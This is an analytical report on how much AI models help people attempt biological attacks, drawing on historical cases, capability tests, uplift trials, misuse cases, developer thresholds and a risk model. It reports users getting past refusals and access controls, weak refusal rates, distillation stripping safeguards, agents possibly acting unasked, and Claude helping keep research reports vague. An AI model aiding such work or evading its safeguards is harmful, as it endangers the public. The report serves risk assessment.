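Knowing what to attempt is hard because even experts disagree about which organisms would cause an epidemic. Language models could lower this barrier by bringing together findings scattered across the scientific literature. Biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data to propose proteins or genetic sequences, might eventually suggest something new. Researchers have already used them to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. But in their biosecurity review, Chan and colleagues found no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that scientists then made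 and tested. They stress that a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous.

Design tools mostly help people who already know a lot, because the user has to judge the tool's designs and then make them. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a meeting of more than 50 experts, says that language models may give more people access to existing abilities, while design tools may raise the limit of what skilled people can do. Access to design tools is hard to control. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5% of the tools that researchers classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

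The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about how much of a barrier practical skill is. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. Language models could lower this barrier by explaining procedures and diagnosing failed experiments. AI agents might also take over some of the computer work, such as analysing data.

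An attacker has to obtain materials and work for months without alarming suppliers or the police. Some companies that make DNA to order, for instance, check what their customers are buying. Language models could help an attacker write a plan, and agents could carry out its online parts. Many of Righetti's interviewees thought this barrier was significantly lower than the laboratory one, but they also stressed that a large share of lone terrorists are incompetent and make planning mistakes.

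An AI agent could in principle take dangerous steps that nobody asked for. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, signed by dozens of scientists and policy experts, notes that research agents are beginning to connect with laboratory robots and might create risks unintentionally. But Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports that there is no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project or obtained biological materials for one. For now, the main concern is an agent that helps a malicious person.

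Lowering several barriers together has a much larger effect than lowering one. Suppose each of the three barriers independently stops nine out of ten attempts, so one attempt in 1,000 gets past them all. If AI removed one barrier, one in 100 would succeed, and if it removed two, one in ten would. But real barriers are not independent. Righetti points out that someone capable enough to succeed in a laboratory is probably also better than average at planning, so the planning barrier stops fewer of the most dangerous people.

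### Aum Shinrikyo, the anthrax letters and the Soviet programme

In the early 1990s, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a government. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that he should hasten the apocalypse. The cult had thousands of members, was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and put a man with postgraduate training in virology in charge of the biology. It tried several times to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without harming anyone. In 1995 it killed people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon.

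*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) investigated why the cult's biological weapons program failed, with help from key insiders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult most likely never had a harmful form of either organism. Several other mistakes would probably have caused the program to fail anyway. The cult's chief biologist had studied viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011) reports Danzig's remark that a trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel".

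The authorities did less to stop the cult. The cult dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990 because it expected a police raid, but the police were investigating a land purchase and didn't know about the weapons. After neighbours complained about a foul smell in 1993, police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

The case therefore supports the view that skill was the main barrier, but it is a single, unusual case. Bleek attributes the failure as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task. A competent adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes, and a language model might now do the same. The cult would still have needed people who could act on the advice and leaders willing to listen to it.

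The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and infected 17 others in the United States. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), investigators concluded that the sender had the necessary expertise and access to highly sophisticated equipment. Their suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory who died before any trial. If he sent the letters, today's AI would have helped him little, because he already had the expertise that Aum Shinrikyo could not buy. The number of victims stayed small partly because anthrax does not spread between people. The case shows that someone with the necessary expertise can also want to cause harm, though this combination is rare.

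The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted more than sixty years, employed tens of thousands of people and had government protection, yet it still had difficulty moving a weapon from one site to another. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute sent its anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan for production, with samples and extensive written instructions. The plant took five years to make it work. Its staff first needed the original scientists to work beside them, and then spent years adapting the process to local conditions.

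Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from both superpowers, gives two more examples in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Leading virologists at a new Soviet facility needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced people to train them. American scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told her they needed about two decades. Both states overcame the skill barrier with money and time, which are hard for a small group in hiding to get.

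### Whether AI can replace learning by doing

The Kazakh plant lacked what researchers call tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. An experienced biologist, for example, may see at a glance that cells look healthy without being able to say how. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some of this knowledge belongs to teams and organisations. No single member has all of it, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up.

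If she is right, better instructions from AI remove only part of the barrier. A beginner may not notice when the advice is wrong, and even correct advice has to be adapted to the equipment and conditions at hand, which takes practice. Skill with one organism transfers poorly to another, so a group that switches organisms after failing, as Aum did, has to start learning again. She also objects to studies that examine a single stage of the work, because each stage of making a weapon requires different skills and someone has to fit the stages together. Secrecy makes all of this harder because it separates people who need to learn from each other.

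Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that people exaggerate the role of tacit knowledge. They argue that people can describe the essentials of a technical project in words, and report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make a bomb. This example is weaker than it first appears, because chemistry is the field where Danzig thinks a recipe may be enough. Their conversations with AI models are more relevant, but they don't show that a novice could follow the guidance successfully.

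There are better reasons to doubt that the historical barrier will last. Many of the standard examples come from the 1980s and 1990s, and Righetti notes that laboratory procedures have since become simpler and training materials more common. The Soviet cases also involved producing weapons in bulk, so they may be a poor guide to what a contagious disease would require. Talent also varies, and if most beginners need years but a few learn quickly, the average doesn't describe the fast learners, who matter most.

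AI can also now interpret photographs of an experiment, and Bengio and colleagues report that some systems can give advice in real time through video and audio. They think such systems can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. That would answer part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection, because a beginner could be corrected while working, as a student is by a supervisor. The beginner would still need manual skill and a team, and would still have to recognise bad advice, although this is a smaller problem when the advice is wrong less often.

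Automated laboratories may replace some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe a system in which AI agents direct a two-armed robot to grow cells, with results comparable to those of a human technician. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that partial automation could spread skills whose scarcity used to hold back weapons development. At present, automation probably helps well-equipped organisations more than individuals, because these laboratories are expensive and their operators can check who is using them and for what.

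The time and effort an attack takes are also a barrier. Righetti estimates, from limited evidence mostly about other kinds of attack, that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. On that assumption, if AI cut the time needed from two years to six months, four times as many would persist to the end. AI could therefore raise the danger by speeding up learning, even if the work stayed difficult.

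Chan and colleagues conclude from the available studies that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones. They also suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about spotting errors. It also suggests that AI will first make an attack possible for people who were already fairly close to being capable of one, and only later, if at all, for complete beginners.

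### Whether anyone wants an uncontrollable disease

Even if AI removed every technical barrier, an attacker would still need a reason to start an epidemic. A government that released a contagious disease could expect it to reach its own population. COVID-19 showed how unpredictably such a disease spreads, and Cross and Carus think this has made governments even less interested in using one. The assassinations they studied all used toxins, which are not contagious. They argue that only an apocalyptic group would want a pandemic, and that exhaustive searches have found no such group today.

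This argument is strong for states, which have populations to protect and many other weapons, but weaker for individuals. The searches that Cross and Carus mention looked for groups, and a single person with the same aim might leave no trace until they acted. Aum also shows that the motive can exist. Asahara taught that only members of his cult would survive the apocalypse, although the cult put its serious efforts into non-contagious agents.

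*Dark Speculation* (2025) summarises Holden Karnofsky's argument that hardly any of the people who could make a biological weapon would want to use one. AI could change that by giving people who do want to use one the skills to make it. The number of capable people would then matter a great deal, even if almost none of them wished to cause harm. If one capable person in ten million attempted an attack in any given year, increasing the number of capable people from 100,000 to ten million would raise the expected rate from one attempt per century to one per year.

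The numbers in this example are invented, but the potential pool really is much larger than the present one. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to attempt an attack, compared with about 20 million who have the money and a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Most attempts would fail. Righetti assumes that people with less training would try less often.

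That rate might also change, because motive depends partly on the chance of success. After his cult's failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Many violent people probably ignore biology today because guns and explosives are easier to use. If AI made a biological attack look achievable, some of them might reconsider.

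## What tests and trials show about AI's help with dangerous biology

Whether AI could make a biological attack achievable depends on how much it helps people do the actual work. Researchers can't ethically let volunteers attempt an attack, so they measure this help indirectly. Many written tests cover what AI models know about biology. Tests closer to real laboratory work are rare because they are slow and expensive, and only one large trial has put beginners in a laboratory with AI to help them.

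### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025 by researchers at SecureBio (a pandemic-prevention non-profit), the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. Its 322 questions concern practical laboratory work. A typical one describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page tracking AI's progress in this area, reports that the answers are hard to find online and that other experts checked the questions. The researchers left out openly hazardous material, so the test covers knowledge that a weapons project would share with ordinary virology.

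TIME reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions within their own fields, about half the score of OpenAI's o3 model. The best model scores have risen since, according to TakeOverBench and SecureBio, which tests some models before release.

| Who took the test | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists with doctorates, in their own fields | 2025 | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2025 | 37.6% |
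| o3 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), before release | June 2026 | about 54% |

The test is unusually hard, which helps explain the experts' low score. To get a question right, the test-taker has to pick out every correct statement, so someone who knows most of the answer scores nothing on it. The questions are also narrow. A virologist who scores 22% may still be very good at the job, where they can repeat an experiment or ask a colleague. The comparison does show that the models know a lot. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, and only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that.

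Some differences between models' scores mean less than they appear to. On another SecureBio test, about human pathogens that especially worry biosecurity experts, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Two models did better on the questions they answered, but one of them, Claude Opus 4, refused to answer more than 90% of the test. The virology test has also changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, describes a version with 279 questions but reports results only for the 107 that need no images, so those results can't be compared directly with the scores in the table.

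SecureBio also let biologists question the models freely. Three of its experts, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours with GPT-5.5. In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched those in a study not yet published. SecureBio's experts judged in the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the newer model gave meaningful help even to specialists, although a human still had to make up for its limited judgement. These are informed impressions, since nobody did the same work without AI for comparison.

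All of these tests measure a model working alone or with an expert tester, but the risk of an attack depends on what an ordinary person can do with the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues studied this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) by giving biology questions and computer tasks to two groups of novices, one with access to language models and the other with only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison.

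That effect is large and clear, but the novices with AI still did worse than the models did alone, so they were not getting all the help the models could give. All the work also took place on a computer, where mistakes had no consequences and the task ended with a correct answer.

### Planning exercises

In a planning exercise, participants write a plan for an attack, and experts mark it. This is closer to what an attacker would do, because participants have to decide for themselves what to ask.

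*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the most influential early exercise, run by RAND. Small teams played attackers. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use one of two language models. Experts rated how workable each plan was on a nine-point scale. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI qualifications, reports that plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

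The RAND result was a useful correction when people were making confident claims with no data, but it wasn't strong evidence that AI was harmless. RAND recruited only 15 teams, so differences in talent between them could easily have hidden a modest effect. The models often refused to help, so the exercise partly measured their safeguards. According to AI CERTs, a team that specialised in overcoming refusals wrote the highest-scoring plan, though a single team is weak evidence. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reviewed the RAND exercise and another early experiment and thought both were more useful for designing better studies than as definitive findings. The models RAND tested were several generations older than today's, so the exercise is now mainly of historical interest.

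In an experiment published the same month as RAND's report, OpenAI avoided the problem of refusals by using a research version of GPT-4. Half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students. Some in each group could use the model and the internet, while the others had only the internet. On a ten-point scale, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern fits the suspicion that people who already know some biology get more out of AI.

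More recent models have produced bigger differences. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks with the model's help and 37% with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

In any planning exercise, a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake that would make it fail, so a higher score may not bring an attacker any closer to success. If AI removed the last serious mistakes, the score would rise only a little, but the danger would rise a lot. Nobody carries out the plans, so the exercises also depend entirely on the graders' opinion about which mistakes are serious.

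### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying something related to biology. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off, so refusals were less of a problem than they had been for RAND.

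The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Hong and colleagues gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to use. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main measure of success, the number of participants who completed all three tasks in the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

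Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. The groups differed by one person, and two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

The trial was therefore much less informative than Hong and colleagues had hoped. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result makes a dramatic benefit for beginners unlikely, but it provides much less evidence about a moderate one.

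Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. The table shows what different values in the interval would mean for beginners who also have AI, if 20% of beginners could complete a certain task using the internet alone.

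| Effect of AI | Beginners who succeed with AI | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 15% | AI gets in the way |
| 1 time | 20% | AI makes no difference |
| 1.42 times | 28% | Central estimate |
| 2.62 times | 52% | AI more than doubles success |

The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, as well as values far above it, which would mean a sizeable one. These values are not all equally likely. Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helps at 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that it makes no difference or hinders. One reason to trust this estimate less than the main result is that the researchers chose the analysis after the trial. Choosing an analysis after seeing the data gives people more opportunities to find an effect, even unintentionally.

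Other results also point towards a modest benefit. About 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For all but one step, more people completed it in the AI group than in the internet group. AI seems to have helped people get started and make more progress, even when they ran out of time to finish.

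The participants' use of AI may explain why it did not help more. They did use it, sending an average of 23 messages a day. But in the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong materials or produced incorrect sequences, and a beginner had little chance of noticing. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. By the end, the AI group considered the models less useful than they had in the second week, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Beginners may learn more about handling cells from watching someone do it than from reading a good explanation.

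The trial also produced some evidence for each side of the dispute about whether AI can replace learning by doing. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although researchers had expected the tacit knowledge involved to make this difficult. The other core tasks were harder than expected.

None of this shows whether a beginner could carry out a real project. The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks and kept the stages separate. It was also harder in one way, because participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study at home, whereas a determined attacker could continue for years.

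### Whether the result still holds

The trial used AI models from mid-2025. Most participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Later models can supply more information and make fewer mistakes, and live video advice from AI might provide some of what the participants got from YouTube. People have also become more used to working with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do.

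However, even better test results in 2026 may not translate into success for beginners. By the time of the 2025 trial, o3 already scored twice as high as virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet models of that standard gave beginners no clear advantage in completing the work. This argument is weaker for the DNA task, where the models' own errors were part of the problem and newer models may avoid many of them. It is stronger where beginners lacked manual skill or could not ask the right question.

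A new trial could settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published one of comparable size with 2026 models. The only other notable randomised laboratory study, by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), had ten participants and was also inconclusive. More importantly, all of this laboratory evidence concerns beginners, and no published trial has measured how much AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work. AI would probably make trained people dangerous sooner than beginners, so a trial of beginners could keep giving reassuring results after that had happened.

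### Viruses designed by AI

The evidence about biological design tools comes from a different kind of experiment, in which experts tried to make something new. King and colleagues (2026) used AI to write the complete genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. According to Scientific American, the researchers, from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, used a natural bacteriophage called ΦX174 as a template. They used two models trained on the genomes of more than two million other bacteriophages.

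The team made nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked, according to CAS, a scientific information service. A mixture of the new viruses killed strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses did not. Such mixtures could eventually help patients with infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

The experiment showed that AI can write an entire working viral genome that differs from anything in nature. AI had previously designed parts, such as single proteins, but there was reason to doubt that a model could get a whole genome right, since many parts have to work together. King and colleagues describe their method as a foundation for designing larger and more complex genomes.

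Designing a human pathogen is still much harder. ΦX174 has one of the smallest genomes of any well-studied virus, with about 5,400 genetic letters, compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes COVID-19. The number of designs that researchers must build and test rises steeply as genomes get longer, which CAS considers a bigger obstacle than computing power. *From prompts to genomes*, a scholarly commentary on such models, points out that a plausible-looking sequence can still fail, because a virus also has to copy itself, package its genes and suit its host. The less a design resembles known viruses, the harder it is to predict what it will do.

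The greatest difference between designing a bacteriophage and designing a virus that infects people is probably testing. A researcher can find out quickly and safely whether a bacteriophage works by adding it to bacteria in a dish, so a success rate of one in 20 is good enough. No similar test reveals whether a new virus would spread among people. Someone trying to design one would have to rely much more on the model's predictions, with less evidence that they are right. Specialists in a leading laboratory did the work, so the experiment also doesn't show whether beginners could do the same.

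### What Anthropic found among its users

Tests and trials cannot show whether anyone is trying to use AI for dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence, describing five cases that the company found on its own service. Anthropic withheld the technical details and the names of the people, institutions and countries.

| Subject of the research | What Anthropic's models did |
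|---|---|
| Changing a mosquito-borne virus, at a military institute | Filters blocked a request for help with a grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing, from Anthropic's weakest models only |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
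| Animal venoms, with medicines as the stated aim | Helped build a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for modifying them |
| Redesigning toxins, for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports, which the researcher asked it to keep vague |

All five involved dual-use research, meaning work that could be used for good or harm. Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, for example, could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but could also produce one. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. The combination of subject, institution and secrecy made the company suspicious. The users had hidden their locations because Anthropic does not offer its service in their countries, and some of the work had links to a military institute or a state programme.

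Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But scientists in a country without access to Claude would have to hide their location even if they were working on vaccines. Anthropic's own conclusion is more cautious. It regards the cases as evidence that scientists linked to states of concern are doing significant dual-use research and regularly get past its access controls, but not that AI-assisted biological threats are imminent.

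The cases provide little evidence about uplift, because nobody knows what the researchers would have achieved without Claude. In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimated that the help was limited and mostly clerical. Writing a grant application in an hour saves a scientist time but doesn't give them a new ability. The five cases are also a selected sample. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic could not see what the same people did with other companies' models or with open-weight models on their own computers.

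Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It argues that the safest way to offer advanced biological abilities is to restrict them to users it has vetted, and these cases support that policy. Outsiders have to take its account largely on trust because the company withheld the identifying details. It had good reason to withhold them, since naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could endanger them.

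Even so, the largest trial studied a different group from the users who worried Anthropic. Its participants were beginners, while those users were trained scientists with laboratories and institutional support. Anthropic's filters also mainly exist to keep beginners from making known weapons, so they barely interfered with the work on venoms and toxins, which involved experts and new molecules.

### Who decides that a model is dangerous

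AI companies have to decide how to release a model before the evidence is clear. To do this, they use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help people with only basic training create known biological threats. It first used the rating in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could provide such help.

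Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns kinds of weapons that already exist, which Anthropic's risk report calls "non-novel", and CB-2 concerns new weapons that could be much more destructive. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reaches CB-1 but not CB-2, so the company thinks the model could give significant help with a known weapon but not with inventing a worse one.

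A company may apply the safeguards tied to a threshold because it can no longer rule out the danger, even if it has not demonstrated that the danger exists. Anthropic says its 2025 models clearly could not give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research. It describes the evidence on its current models as uncertain and says it strengthened the safeguards out of caution.

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because of biological risk, and OpenAI rated GPT-5 "High". Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could use both models but got no clear benefit in completing the core tasks. The companies may have been too cautious, or the trial may have been too small to detect the help that worried them. Caution was sensible in either case, because a company that waited for a conclusive laboratory trial would have released several more models before the results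 came out.

These ratings are largely the developers' own judgements. Each company writes its own thresholds, chooses most of the tests and decides what the results mean. Outside organisations have a limited role. SecureBio had eight days with the test versions of GPT-5.5. It chose its own methods and published its scores, but OpenAI decided the rating. A company has a commercial reason to avoid a rating that would force it to restrict a product, but it may also benefit from a reputation for building extremely powerful models, so the bias could go either way.

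A rating reduces the danger only if the safeguards that follow from it work. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group, SecureBio tested it with its safeguards on. The model answered 99% of harmless biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

Each company's ratings also cover only its own models. Anthropic reports that other developers have secretly collected large numbers of Claude's answers to train their own models. Its research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the answers are about biology, but that Claude's safeguards do not carry over.

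## From AI assistance to the yearly probability of an epidemic

A laboratory trial can show a company how many more beginners succeed with its model, but not how much more likely an epidemic has become. That also depends on how many people would try, how many of them the authorities would stop, and whether the disease would spread. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a general way to turn AI test results into estimates of harm. It concludes that the links are too complex for any formula to convert one directly into the other, and relies on expert judgement for the steps in between. Righetti takes a similar approach to attacks in which up to five people acting alone start an epidemic.

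### The six inputs

Righetti's model multiplies six quantities:

1. The number of people with a given level of training and enough money.
2. The share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered.
3. The share of those who would also succeed in the real world, without the police or suppliers stopping them.
4. The share of these capable people who would try in a given year.
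5. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, meaning more than 10,000 deaths.
6. The number of deaths if it does.

The first five give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and multiplying that by the sixth gives the expected deaths per year. Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology (specialists), people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering (graduates), and everyone else who has the money.

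Some inputs have much better evidence than others. Degrees, wealth and deaths from natural epidemics are all well documented. But when Righetti wrote, nobody had published a trial of beginners in a laboratory, so the second input is based mostly on opinion. In an earlier assessment, 12 experts gave a highly skilled person a 55–75% chance of making a virus. Answers to a later survey implied about 11%, and Righetti chose 20%.

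### The risk without further help from AI

Two details in the summary tables need correcting for the inputs to multiply to the reported results. The tables give 67% as the share of specialists who "would still be caught or stopped", but the chapter on the inputs shows that about two-thirds of them succeed. If the label were right, the world would have roughly 300,000 capable people, more than three times the 89,000 that Righetti reports. The summary also rounds the success rate of the least trained group from 0.05% to 0.1%, which doubles the number of capable people in it. The table below uses the chapter's values.

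| | Specialists | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Would not be stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try each year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.585% | 0.156% | 0.026% |

Together, the three groups have about a 0.77% chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, or one attack every 130 years. Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is about 0.15%. This matches his own result, which has a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. (In one passage he puts the share of graduates who would not be stopped at 50% instead of 26%. Using 50% for both less trained groups would only raise the answer to about 0.19%.)

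Specialists make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three-quarters of the risk. They are much more likely to succeed, and Righetti also thinks they are more likely to try, partly because they know such an attack is possible.

Righetti reports about 2,000 expected deaths a year, but 0.15% of his figure for deaths in an epidemic, 2.5 million, is about 3,800. The figures differ because he ran 100,000 simulations, each with a different value for every input, and reported the median result. The 2.5 million seems to be a mean, which a few very large epidemics pull upwards. If deaths follow a lognormal distribution, where most values are fairly small and a few are very large, his range of 100,000 to 10 million has a median of about one million. That median gives about 1,500 deaths a year, which is closer to the simulated result.

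Using medians throughout would still leave a problem, because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. Suppose two numbers are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9. Each has a median of 2, but their sum has a median of 10, because five of the nine possible combinations include at least one 9. The same thing happens when Righetti combines his three groups. Their separate yearly chances of an attack in the simulation are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%, which add up to 0.5%, but he reports about 1% for the three combined.

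Using the median also makes the danger look smaller. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should care about the mean, because it gives rare disasters their full weight. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, their mean is about four times their median, or around 8,000 deaths a year, though the actual number would be zero in almost every year.

### What changes when AI helps

Righetti's assisted case describes a future AI that passes two tests. In a three-month randomised trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of national security experts rates seven out of nine. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in an earlier exercise.

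Righetti then has to guess what else would change. He assumes that an AI this useful would also double the success rate of specialists and raise that of the least trained group to 1%. He doubles the share of capable people without doctorates who would try, since an attack would look more achievable. He keeps the same share who would not be stopped, even though AI helps with planning, because the newly capable people would be less talented on average than the few who could succeed before.

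| | Specialists | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could make a known virus | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Capable people | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 |
| Would try each year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 1.17% | 3.43% | 1.04% |

Multiplying the total by 20% gives a 1.1% yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti's simulation gives a 1.0% chance (interval 0.15% to 13%) and about 14,000 expected deaths a year. If the assisted case applied for the next four years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 4%, compared with 0.6% at the baseline rate.

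The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members rarely want to attack. Graduates now account for most of the risk.

A trial would measure how much AI raises graduates' success rate, which accounts for only about a third of the increase. If AI raised that rate from 1% to 11% and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 0.47%. The other two-thirds of the increase depends on Righetti's assumptions about specialists, the least trained group and people's willingness to try. These assumptions are reasonable, but a successful trial would not confirm them.

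Righetti also considers an AI that helps people find a more dangerous virus. Such an AI raises the yearly probability only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 because he assumes an epidemic of that virus would kill about four times as many people.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the baseline of 0.15% and moves one input at a time from the bottom to the top of Righetti's 90% interval.

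| Input | Range | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists who would try | 0.03 to 3 per million | 0.05% to 1.2% |
| Graduates who would try | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 0.13% to 0.43% |
| Number of specialists with enough money | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.07% to 0.35% |
| Specialists who could make a virus | 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.33% |
| Attacks that become epidemics | 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.31% |
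| Graduates who could make a virus | 0.1% to 4% | 0.13% to 0.25% |

The yearly probability of an epidemic depends far more on how often specialists would try to cause one than on anything else. The skill of graduates, which is close to what laboratory trials measure, matters least until AI raises it well beyond its present range. For expected deaths, the size of the epidemic matters about as much as how often specialists would try, because both range over a factor of 100.

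An AI that made attacks easier and also made more people want to attempt one would be much more dangerous than either change suggests by itself. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the success rate of graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share who would attempt an attack rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

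Motive is also the input with the least evidence. Righetti found about two people with science degrees in 30 years who might have chosen a contagious disease if they could, which implies roughly 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Plots to kill US presidents, which he uses as a comparison, are about ten times as common, and his figure for graduates lies between the two rates. Experts in a survey gave much higher rates, but he thought some of their answers were unreasonable and treated them as an upper limit.

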